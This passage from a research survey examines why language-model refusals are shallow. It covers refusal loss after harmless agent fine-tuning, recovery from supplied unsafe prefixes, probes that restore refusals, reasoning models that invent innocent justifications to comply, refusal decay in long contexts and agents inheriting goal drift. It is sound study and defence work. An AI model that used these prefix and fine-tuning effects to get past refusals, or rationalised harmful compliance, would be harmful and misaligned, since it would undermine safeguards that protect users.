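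Left-to-right generation, the basis of Bach and colleagues' account, is probably not the whole cause either. *A2D* (2025) applied the per-token KL test to diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a response in any order. In these models too, safety training had a strong effect on the first steps of generation and a weaker effect on later ones. States missing from the training data could explain the pattern in both kinds of model, because diffusion models may also lack examples of abandoning a half-finished harmful answer.

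### Losing refusals through harmless training

If safety depends mostly on how a response begins, any later training that changes those openings could weaken it. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested this by training models on harmless agent tasks, in which a model navigates websites or writes and runs code, and then giving them harmful tasks of the same kinds.

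| Task type and model | Harmful tasks completed, before → after | Harmful tasks refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Web, Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| Web, GLM-4-9B | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Web, Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| Code, GLM-4-9B | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Code, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
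| Code, GPT-4o-mini | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Code, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

The models completed more harmful tasks in all eight cases, but weaker refusals explain only part of this. On web tasks, GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often after training, but they also became better at using websites, a skill that can help with harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. Weaker refusals had the clearest effect on Llama's code tasks, where its success on harmless tasks stayed at 71.8% but its refusals nearly disappeared and it completed many more harmful tasks.

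Before the training, every refusal that Llama gave on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, Llama assigned most of the probability at the start of a response to tokens that begin carrying out the task. When Hahm and colleagues made the trained model start every response with "I can't", its refusal rate on web tasks rose from zero to 100%.

On code tasks, the same opening raised the refusal rate only from 2.6% to 11.1%, and the model still completed 48.1% of the harmful tasks, down from 63.4%. Apparently it could write "I can't" and then do the task anyway, so a refusal opening does not always lead to a refusal. The opening also caused over-refusal, with success on harmless tasks falling from 22.4% to 10.3% on the web and from 84.3% to 46.8% in code.

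Qi and colleagues also tested the role of the opening by limiting how far further training could change a model's predictions for the first five tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the limit, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model's summaries were almost as good. This is fairly direct evidence that most of the loss of safety came from changes to the first few tokens. However, training the Gemma model on the same summaries barely affected its safety even without the limit, so models differ in how easily they lose their refusals.

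### How far the results apply to frontier models

The KL and gradient results come mainly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, some of them several years old. Qi and colleagues chose Llama 2 and Gemma in 2024 because they considered these models' safety training the closest to that of frontier proprietary models, which was a reasonable justification then but is a weaker one now.

Current frontier models are much larger, and many write a reasoning trace before they answer. A trace rarely opens with a refusal, so the decision to help or decline may come hundreds of tokens into the response. In the card-theft example from Yong and Bach, the model first identified the harm and only later generated reasons to help, then did so. Developers also now train some models to give safe partial help, which has no standard opening.

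Recent work on other models is mixed. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method that trains reasoning models for safety with rewards that a program can verify. The trained models' KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer on harmful requests, but stayed low on general requests. So shallowness seems to depend on the training method, although high divergence by itself doesn't prove that the model can recover. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow, but cites Qi and colleagues for this. Its method moves the safety decision from the refusal opening to a short assessment that the model writes before its reply.

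Outside researchers can't easily check whether refusal training mostly changes the first tokens in closed models, because the KL test requires token probabilities from both the aligned model and its base model, and companies don't normally release the base model. Hahm and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash became less safe after harmless training, so that weakness is not confined to small open models. But they couldn't control how those models' responses began, so they couldn't test the role of the opening.

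Making a model larger seems unlikely to solve the problem on its own. A larger model may generalise better to situations it hasn't seen, but if its safety examples are all immediate refusals, it has had no more practice than a small one at recovering once a response has become unsafe. The training data probably matter more, and a developer who includes examples of recovery could extend safety beyond the first tokens in a model of any size. Young recommends measuring how likely a model is to return to safe behaviour at several points in a response, as well as how often it refuses at the start. A company could run that test on its own models without publishing the weights or training data.

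## What happens after a response has started to go wrong

If refusal training mostly changes the first tokens of a response, a model that has started to comply may have learned little that would bring it back to a safe answer. To test this, researchers usually have a model continue from an unsafe prefix, a partial response or reasoning trace that is already heading towards an unsafe completion. The model may continue in that direction, refuse, or return to a safe answer. The recovery rate is the share of these continuations that end safely.

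For harm that counts once per response, the risk is a product:

$$P(\text{unsafe completion}) = P(\text{deviation})\times(1-\text{recovery rate})$$

A test that supplies the unsafe opening of a response measures only how often the model recovers from it. Suppose a model begins an unsafe response to one in 10,000 harmful requests and never recovers. It will fail every such test but still handle the other 9,999 requests safely, unless someone else can write the opening of its response.

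The recovery rate may also depend on whether the model produced the deviation itself or a tester supplied it. When a model deviates on its own, the cause probably persists. Yong and Bach found that s1.1-7B already tended towards compliance before it generated any text, whereas a normally safe model given an unsafe prefix may not have that tendency. However, a tester can supply text far more harmful than anything the model would write. Most of the evidence comes from supplied prefixes, so the measured recovery rates may be too high or too low for spontaneous deviations.

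### Continuing another model's reasoning

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind before proposing RECAP, a method for training recovery. The experiment used 313 harmful requests and six models. Five of the models, whose names start with DS, had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the sixth, Qwen3-4B, came from a different family. Each model had to continue from the first 200 words of reasoning by the least safe DS model, DSQwen-1.5B, and separately from the first 200 words by the safest, DSQwen-32B. GPT-4o judged the final answers, and the table gives the percentage it judged safe.

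| Model | Own reasoning throughout | After 200 words from DSQwen-1.5B | After 200 words from DSQwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSQwen-1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| DSQwen-7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| DSLlama-8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| DSQwen-14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| DSQwen-32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

The less safe reasoning cut the scores of the four other DS models by an average of 36.4% in relative terms, or about 21 percentage points. The safer reasoning raised the scores of the four smaller DS models by 91.7% on average, mainly because DSQwen-1.5B's score more than tripled. DSQwen-14B gained less than two points.

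Two cells in the table work as a control. When DSQwen-1.5B and DSQwen-32B each continued from its own reasoning, their scores barely changed, so supplying a prefix seems to have little effect by itself.

Qwen3-4B is the exception, because its score fell even with the safer model's reasoning. But that model, DSQwen-32B, is safer only than others in its own family. It scored 72.2, which makes it much less safe than Qwen3-4B, so Qwen3-4B also moved towards the level of the model that wrote the opening.

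The models also recovered fairly often. DSQwen-1.5B gave unsafe answers after 86.7% of its own openings. Qwen3-4B gave safe answers after 76.7% of the same openings, so it must have recovered from at least 73% of those that DSQwen-1.5B completed unsafely. The same calculation gives between 25% and 41% for DSQwen-32B, although it is eight times the size of Qwen3-4B. Training appears to matter more than size here. Some of the openings may not yet have been unsafe after 200 words, which would make recovery look easier than it is.

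Peng and colleagues saw the same pattern with overcautious reasoning, which produced more over-refusal, and with faulty mathematics. The models seem to have a general tendency to follow the reasoning already in their context, and unsafe completions are one result.

### Refusal by depth

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) measured how the chance of a refusal changes with the length of an unsafe prefix. The researchers began the tested model's response with the opening of a harmful answer written by another model, then searched the next 50 tokens for the usual refusal phrases. The full harmful answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens.

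On one common set of harmful requests, models including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss refused almost every time without a prefix, but less than 10% of the time after a 25-token prefix. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens. Models trained with Qi and colleagues' method to refuse partway through a response still refused about 40% of the time after 500 tokens, and less often after longer prefixes.

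These results look much worse than those of Peng and colleagues, partly because the test is stricter. A model that stopped producing harmful text after a paragraph, or switched to harmless advice without a stock phrase, would count as a failure. The prefixes also differ, since one contains the start of a harmful answer and the other contains only reasoning that comes before the answer.

### Bringing a refusal back without retraining

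Chat software places a few marker tokens, called the assistant header, between the user's message and the model's response. Safety training repeatedly has the model refuse immediately after this header. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the header again in the middle of a harmful response, the models often refused.

To find out why, they looked at hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token. They took 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful, and recorded hidden states every 25 tokens. At each point they recorded one state at the last token the model had written and another at a header inserted there. Then they trained a simple classifier, a linear probe, to tell harmful from harmless responses. It computes a weighted sum

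$$z = w\cdot h + b$$

from the hidden state $h$, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that it learns from labelled examples, and flags the response if $z$ is above a threshold.

The probe was right more than 99.5% of the time at the header tokens in every model family, but it was consistently less accurate at the last written token. Immediately after the user's message, the states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. As the response went on, they moved apart at the header but became more mixed at the written tokens. The header word that names the speaker carried one of the strongest signals, and an ordinary line break carried a much weaker one.

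Any-Depth Alignment uses this in two ways. In the "rethinking" version, the system copies the response at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these tokens contain a refusal, the system stops the response and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the response, without showing the user the check. In the probe version, the classifier reads the hidden state at the inserted header and stops the response if it detects harm. Neither version changes the model's parameters.

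Rethinking raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. With the probe version, the refusal rate stayed near 100% in all the open models for prefixes of up to 2,500 tokens. The table compares methods on Gemma 2 9B after 500 harmful tokens. Its last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

| Method | Refusals, range over four test sets | Refusals or false alarms on XSTest |
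|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% to 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Training to refuse partway through | 47.0% to 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its response is harmful | 95.0% to 99.2% | 20.6% |
| Separate classifier (Llama Guard 4) | 91.0% to 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Rethinking | 79.2% to 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe | 99.7% to 100% | 0.4% |

The last column mixes two measures. The first two rows count the model's own refusals, and the others appear to count only each check's alarms. Any-Depth Alignment can't prevent the model from refusing a harmless question at the start, so the probe's 0.4% would add to the model's usual over-refusal.

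### Costs and false alarms

A probe check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, however long the response is. A separate safety classifier takes nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a response of 10,000 tokens. Rethinking takes more computation than the probe because the model must generate up to 20 extra tokens for every 100.

Some harmful text can reach the user before the next check. The probe also requires access to hidden states, which customers of a hosted model don't normally have. Anyone who runs an open model can switch the checks off.

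The risk of a false alarm also compounds with repeated checks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check and independent errors, a harmless 10,000-token response checked every 100 tokens would have about a 10% chance of being interrupted. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as a false alarm if the probe flagged it at any point, so their figures account for repeated checks, but many of their harmless tasks have short answers. The probe's highest false-alarm rate for Gemma on any of seven standard sets of harmless tasks was 1.8%.

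The probe held up better under later training than the model's trained ability to recover. A Gemma model trained to recover refused 90% of the time after a 100-token prefix, but only 10% of the time after 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions. The probe's detection rate was still above 99% after 1,000 steps.

Zhang and colleagues also tested manipulated requests, where the model wrote the harmful text itself. This is closer to a spontaneous deviation, although an outsider still caused it. The probe reduced the success rate of these attempts on Gemma from over 50% to 2%, so it also works on text the model wrote itself.

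### Registering harm without acting on it

A small DeepSeek reasoning model often failed to refuse after rethinking, even though the probe still detected nearly all the harmful responses, which shows that information about the harm was present in the model.

A probe alone is weak evidence that a model registers harm in any deeper sense, because hidden states summarise the text so far, and after several hundred harmful tokens almost any good summary will reveal the subject. Rethinking is better evidence, because the model itself refuses when the only change is a header. The header probably works by making the hidden state resemble the start of a response, where safety training had the most effect. If so, the same shallowness that leaves later positions exposed also makes the header so effective.

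Other experiments show the same gap between recognition and action. Yong and Bach asked their reasoning models directly whether each request was safe, and the models called 95% to 99% of the harmful ones unsafe. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), signs of a safety concern appeared while a medical model was still reading the request, for 11 of the 14 requests it refused and none of the 20 harmless ones. But they also appeared for all six harmful requests it answered. The language of refusal distinguished the refused requests from those six, and it mostly emerged only once the model began to write.

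*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in some reasoning models an internal refusal signal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last tokens before the answer. Phi and Qwen3 reasoning models showed little or no drop.

If these models already recognize harm, developers may need to teach them less about what is harmful and more about what to do partway through a harmful response. This also means that a model's ability to label a request as harmful is only weak evidence that it will decline the request.

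### Models that reason themselves out of refusing

Yong and Bach still provide the clearest cases of spontaneous deviation. The models they studied, which ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, invented innocent reasons for harmful requests. Developers had trained these models by imitation, reinforcement learning or both. Yong and Bach searched the thousand reasoning examples used to train one of the models, s1.1, for common phrases of self-persuasion, such as those about a hypothetical case or a curious user, and found none. So s1.1 did not simply copy the habit from those examples.

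It is harder to say whether those sentences cause the unsafe answer. Refusals returned when Yong and Bach raised the internal harm signal, which shows that the outcome could still be changed just after such a sentence. But the model might have complied without the sentence too.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open reasoning models on several thousand harmful and harmless requests. A probe used the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. The identity of that first token was almost no help in predicting refusal.

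They then let each model reason about a request eight times, cut each trace at several points and generated eight final responses from each cut. If a share $q$ of the eight are refusals, the quantity

$$4q(1-q)$$

is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only the first 20% of the reasoning, its average was already below 0.2 in every model. A value of 0.2 corresponds to about 95% of responses falling on the same side. The average may also hide a minority of requests on which the outcome was still wide open.

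The text often made the outcome seem less settled than it was. The models' reasoning sometimes alternated between reasons to refuse and reasons to comply, but about 74% of these swings occurred when at least 95% of the responses already had the same outcome. In such cases, a sentence about a security professional is probably more a justification for the decision than a cause of it.

This is unfavourable for recovery, since a model that leans towards compliance early in its reasoning will rarely switch to refusing. It also suggests that the hazard is concentrated near the start, so a longer trace would add less risk than it would if the hazard per token were constant. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found a refusal signal that lasts until the end of the reasoning and then drops. The two results may not conflict, because Ri and colleagues tested Qwen and Phi models, the families in which that late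 drop was small or absent.

Some models recover from their unsafe reasoning. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes reasoning traces in which a model considers unsafe ideas and then returns to a safe response. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found cases where a model explored harmful details and then refused. It also found cases where fairly harmless reasoning about a fictional game led to a harmful answer.

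### Does longer reasoning make answers less safe?

In models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, longer reasoning seems to make unsafe answers more likely. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) limited the reasoning of three such models to various lengths, up to 1,024 tokens. On plainly harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers fell almost steadily as the limit tightened, and it was lowest with no reasoning. On requests that disguised their purpose, the share stayed high until the limit was down to a few dozen tokens, then fell sharply. A 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cites earlier work in which shortening the reasoning also made answers less harmful.

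gpt-oss-20b showed the opposite in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026). Here the harmful purpose was not obvious, and the model had to infer it from pieces of a long text. As the reasoning effort rose over three settings, the share of safe responses went from 7% to 60% and then 76%. Failures to identify the harm fell from 72.7% to 13.0%.

These results are compatible if reasoning gives a model more chances both to detect a hidden purpose and, once it has detected the harm, to generate a justification for helping. Which effect is stronger would then depend on the model's training and on how obvious the harm is.

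None of these experiments measures the hazard, which would require counting new deviations among traces that are still safe. Limiting a trace to 100 tokens also changes how the model moves from reasoning to answering, and a refusal may be more likely simply because the answer begins sooner.

### A formula for the tipping point

In October 2026, the journal *Patterns* published a formula for predicting when a model's output will switch from acceptable to harmful, which Live Science covered in *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University had derived a version for a single attention head in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). An attention head is one of the units a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one.

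Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, represent the conversation so far, acceptable content and harmful content by vectors $P$, $B$ and $D$. The dot product of two vectors is large when they are long and point the same way. The simplified model produces whichever kind of content has the larger dot product with an attention-weighted average of everything so far. After $n$ acceptable sentences, harmful content wins if

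$$e^{P\cdot B/\tau}(P\cdot D-P\cdot B)+n\,e^{B\cdot B/\tau}(B\cdot D-B\cdot B)>0$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant and the exponentials set how much attention each part receives. Solving for $n$ gives the tipping point:

$$n^*=\frac{(P\cdot B-P\cdot D)\,e^{P\cdot B/\tau}}{(B\cdot D-B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/\tau}}$$

The numerator is the head start the conversation gives acceptable content, and the denominator is how much each acceptable sentence reduces it. Suppose the head start is 0.25, each acceptable sentence reduces it by 0.10, and the exponentials are equal. Then $n^*$ is 2.5, which rounds up to 3, so the model writes three acceptable sentences and a harmful fourth. If the head start is negative, the first sentence is already harmful. If acceptable sentences reinforce acceptable content, the output never switches from acceptable to harmful.

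In this formula, acceptable text can push a model towards harm only if $B\cdot D$ exceeds $B\cdot B$, which requires $D$ to be a longer vector than $B$. Real models rescale their vectors before attention, which removes much of any difference in length, but they also apply learned transformations that could restore it. A follow-up paper, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), leaves out those transformations and the order of the tokens, and uses one effective head per layer. Johnson and Huo argue that such details shift the tipping point without removing it. In 50 simulated transformer blocks with random weights, the output tipped after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 4 in the simple version.

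The main test in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) used seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters and three loaded questions, about the shape of the Earth, vaccines and hurting people. In 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 excluding two borderline ones, the formula correctly predicted whether harmful or false content would appear immediately or later.

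That result is less impressive than it looks, because tipping was usually immediate. In the earlier test with six of the models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13. A method with a 13-in-18 chance of being right on each case would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time. All seven models are plain text predictors without refusal training, so the tests could not show how trained refusals are lost. Johnson and Huo had no access to the internal vectors of commercial chatbots, so they could compare only general patterns for those systems.

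Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports that the same questions produced only undesirable answers in one order and only acceptable ones in another. The formula adds up the contributions of earlier messages, and the sum is the same in any order. It can therefore explain the result only through the model's own replies, which differ between the two orders and become part of the conversation. That would be a case of early answers steering later ones, though in models much weaker than current chatbots.

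Johnson and Huo hope that phones will one day use the formula as a warning light, but its known errors would be a problem. The vectors disagreed with the meaning of whole sentences in two cases, both involving negation. In one, a model wrote that the Earth is not flat, and the vectors placed the sentence with the false ones. Refusals often name the harmful act, so the warning light might well come on while a model was refusing.

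## Whether refusals weaken over long conversations and agent runs

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI said this happens because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the conversation grows.

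Several things could produce that pattern. More messages mean more chances to fail, even if the risk per message stays the same. A user may write differently after hours of conversation than at the start. A very long context may make the model worse in general, including at refusing. The last possibility is compounding error, in which an early concession makes later ones more likely.

### What a fair test needs

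A refusal rate that falls over a long interaction is evidence of weakening refusals only if the request stays the same, and in many multi-turn tests it changes. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which trains models that handle images and text, attributes the drop in safety over several turns to the combination of longer dialogue and progressively stronger attacks. Tests with a persistent adversarial user have a similar problem. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) saw safe responses fall from 85–100% in the first reply to 15–44% by the 51st, but the conversation's length, the user's pressure and the model's own earlier answers all changed together.

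To separate these causes, a tester would change one at a time and keep the user's tone the same. They could vary only the length by adding harmless text, and only the content by replacing a history that contains a concession with an equally long one that doesn't.

The tester should also count first failures among conversations that are still clean, as the Kaplan–Meier estimate does in medical studies of patient survival. If $n_t$ conversations are still clean just before turn $t$ and $d_t$ of them fail at that turn, the estimated hazard is $d_t/n_t$, which goes into the survival formula used earlier for agent runs. A conversation that ends early leaves the count without registering as a failure. *SaFeR-Steer* reports this estimate up to turn 8. Refusals are decaying only if $d_t/n_t$ rises with $t$ for the same request.

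A test also has to distinguish refusal from inability, because an agent that has lost track of its task may neither refuse nor do harm. A tester can detect this by giving the agent harmless tasks that need the same skills, and by counting refusals, completed tasks and failed attempts separately.

### Refusals after up to 200,000 tokens of padding

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) meets several of these conditions. The researchers used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, such as fraud or disinformation, for agents to carry out with simulated tools. It also includes harmless tasks. They chose the easiest version, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that the agents could do the tasks in a short context. They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding. In the main experiment, the padding was random tokens placed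 after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit of 128,000 | Fell by 10 points |
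| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the most tested |

It is uncertain how much Grok's refusal rate fell, because the paper is inconsistent. Its abstract gives the figures in the table, but its results section reports that the rate halved.

These results contradict any simple law in which refusals fade with length. Suppose that every extra token weakened refusals by the same proportion, so that after $L$ tokens the refusal rate was

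$$R(L)=R(0)\,e^{-kL}$$

For Grok, an eightfold fall over 200,000 tokens would mean that refusals halve about every 67,000 tokens. But GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose eightfold over the same distance, so its $k$ would have to be equally large and negative. Even a negative $k$ fails for longer contexts, because another eightfold rise would take the refusal rate above 100%. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000. The same padding also reduced performance less when it came before the task than after it.

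At 200,000 tokens, Grok couldn't complete even harmless tasks, so its low refusal rate doesn't show that it had become willing to do harm. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original value. The share of tasks it didn't refuse dropped from 95% to 60%, and its ability, judging by the harmless tasks, halved. Together those changes would leave about 32% of the original score, which roughly accounts for the fall.

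Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals, so the increase may not mean that the model had become more careful. A model might decline a task because it can no longer work out what to do.

Some refusals came only after the agent had called at least one tool. These were a small share overall but became relatively more common with longer contexts, especially for Grok. Recovering late is better than not refusing at all, but by then the agent may have gathered information for a fraud or sent a message. A test that checks only the final response would miss those actions.

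The experiment isolates the effect of a long context fairly well, but it doesn't test whether errors compound. The agents didn't write the padding, so it contained no concessions of theirs, and they made no decisions while reading its 200,000 tokens. In a real run, most of the context would be tool results and the agent's own earlier actions, which could have quite different effects.

### Prohibitions and required actions

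Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether agents keep following rules during ordinary work, using 4,416 trials on 12 models. In each trial, an agent investigated a fault in a web application and, at turn 2, read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points or the word "however".

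The agent received the same final request, for a summary of the incident, after a varying number of routine turns, and a program checked the summary against the rules. No user pressed the agent to break a rule.

Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that models become less likely to follow prohibitions as a conversation goes on, but keep following requirements.

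The evidence for the general claim is narrow. The fall from 73% to 33% concerns one prohibition in one model, with 30 trials at each depth. In the same trials, Mistral's compliance with the bans on first-person language and "however" never fell below 90%, although its compliance with a ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%. Gamage also gives results for each rule in three other models. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell steadily from 60% to 10%. Nemotron's compliance fluctuated without a steady trend, and Gemma 4 complied almost perfectly throughout.

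Required actions did not always persist either. Qwen was supposed to end every response with a short marker, but did so less than half the time at every depth. Nemotron included the incident number in 37% of summaries at turn 5 and in all of them at turn 25.

#### Does an obeyed prohibition disappear from view?

Gamage considers one explanation based on what the model can see in its earlier responses. Each time it writes the required incident number, it leaves an example to copy in its next response, but when it avoids a bullet point, nothing in the text shows that it followed a rule. The only reminder of the prohibition is the policy file at turn 2, which competes with more and more text for the model's attention. Gamage regards this competition as the main cause, and copying as a possible reason why the model keeps performing the required actions.

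Nemotron's improvement fits the idea that required outputs reinforce themselves, but other results fit it less well. Qwen never got into the habit of adding its closing marker, even though the marker would also leave a visible example. Most of the other prohibitions held, although obeying them leaves no trace either. A ban may instead fail mainly when it goes against a strong habit, such as models' tendency to use bullet points when they summarise an incident.

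The amount of text only partly explains the failures. Token count, but not turn count, predicted failures across the trials. But when Gamage repeated the trials with about 10,000 tokens of extra tool descriptions, the effect varied. For Mistral, the descriptions cut compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50% at turn 5, but made little difference or helped slightly from turn 13 onwards. In two other models, neutral descriptions of similar length produced much less of the effect, or none. If length alone weakened the rule, the extra text should have reduced compliance by a similar amount in every case.

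#### A constant hazard can produce the same curve

Obeying a ban on bullet lists leaves no visible sign in the context, but if the model writes a list at turn 10, that list is still there at turn 16, and the model may copy its format. Gamage acknowledges that such copying may have inflated the failure rates.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $a$ be the chance that a response breaks the rule when the one before obeyed it, and $b$ the chance when the one before broke it. Neither changes during the run. The share of runs that break the rule at the $n$th response is then

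$$v_n=(1-v_{n-1})\,a+v_{n-1}\,b$$

Starting from $v_0=0$, this gives

$$v_n=\frac{a}{1-b+a}\left(1-(b-a)^n\right)$$

This is the earlier three-state model of agent runs, with the irreversible failures removed. The table uses $a=10\%$ and $b=98\%$ and counts responses from turn 3, the first after the model reads the policy.

| Turn | Mistral's measured compliance with the bullet-point ban | Compliance with a constant hazard and copying |
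|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 73% |
| 10 | 53% | 47% |
| 13 | 37% | 37% |
| 16 | 33% | 31% |
| 20 | 27% | 25% |
| 25 | 20% | 21% |

The close match is weak evidence that copying is the cause, because a model with two adjustable numbers can easily fit six points on a smooth curve. A hazard that rises with length could also fit them without any copying. Bullet points also suit the final summary better than the routine turns. But the calculation shows that a steep fall in compliance doesn't establish refusal decay, just as Mittal's falling accuracy per step didn't establish a rising hazard.

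Gamage suggests testing whether earlier violations or length causes the drop in compliance by giving the model a late turn with an artificially perfect history. If compliance returned to its early level, the earlier violations would have been the cause, and if it stayed low, the cause would be length.

#### From formatting rules to refusals

Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points has the same structure as a ban on revealing passwords, since both are instructions to suppress something and neither comes from safety training. Whether the two bans weaken at the same rate is untested, and a model may well treat the password ban as more important.

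Trained refusals differ more from the rule against bullet points, which existed only in the policy file. A model's tendency to refuse a harmful request comes from its training, and the request is usually close by in the context. In Serval's ledger runs, inserted blocks of text harmed the running count far more than the additions. The count depended on a number from an earlier step, while each addition could be done without one. By analogy, an operator's prohibition from many turns ago may weaken more easily than a trained refusal, though nobody has compared the two directly.

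### Does restating the rule help?

Gamage writes that restating the rules restores compliance, but none of the trials tested this. Gamage suggests restating them at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral. By about those turns, half the responses already break the ban on bullet points, so restating a rule about passwords then would be far too late.

Whether restating the rule works probably depends on why compliance fell. If the rule has become hard to find among thousands of tokens, a fresh copy should help. If the model is copying its own violations, they will still be in the context after the reminder and will counteract it.

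Evidence from elsewhere is encouraging but indirect. Reminders returned all 20 of Serval's altered runs to the correct count, but they supplied the right number, which is more help than restating a rule. Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 handled harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn conversations. This suggests that explicit instructions still have some effect later in a conversation, but it doesn't show that repeating them makes a model refuse again once it has stopped. Zhang and colleagues came closer to showing this when they restored refusals in the middle of a harmful response by reinserting the assistant header, without stating any rule.

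Another option is to remove the deviations instead of adding reminders. This worked in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, while taking a majority vote among several answers helped very little. In a safety setting, though, deleting old messages could also delete evidence that a user means harm.

### Agents that inherit another agent's drift

Research on goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from the goal in its instructions, provides the clearest test of how earlier deviations affect an agent. *Technical Report* (2025) measured this drift over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, in settings where pursuing one goal meant sacrificing another. Every agent drifted more when it faced pressure towards the competing goal and had to adapt over a long run. The report links this partly to a tendency to repeat patterns, which grows with context length.

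In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading version with newer models. The agent managed a fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and stakeholder messages urged it to cut emissions. They measured drift essentially as the share of money the agent had put into stocks that served the wrong goal. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the seven newer models and variants showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

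Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o-mini run for 30 steps and had the newer models continue from its drifted history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal.

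This comparison separates the effect of content from that of length better than Hadeliya and colleagues' or Gamage's does. Under the same kind of pressure, these models stayed on course after 30 steps of clean history, but several deviated after 30 steps of drifted history. So deviations in the context can cause further deviations. As with Serval's running count, a model that almost never deviated on its own could still be bad at recovering from earlier deviations.

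The deviations came from another model, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent behaves after its own deviations. The new agent also inherited the portfolio, and part of its measured drift came from failing to repair the damage. In a related test, agents that took over put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones. The strength of the effect also depended heavily on the setting, as the researchers found when they moved the experiment to a simulated emergency room.

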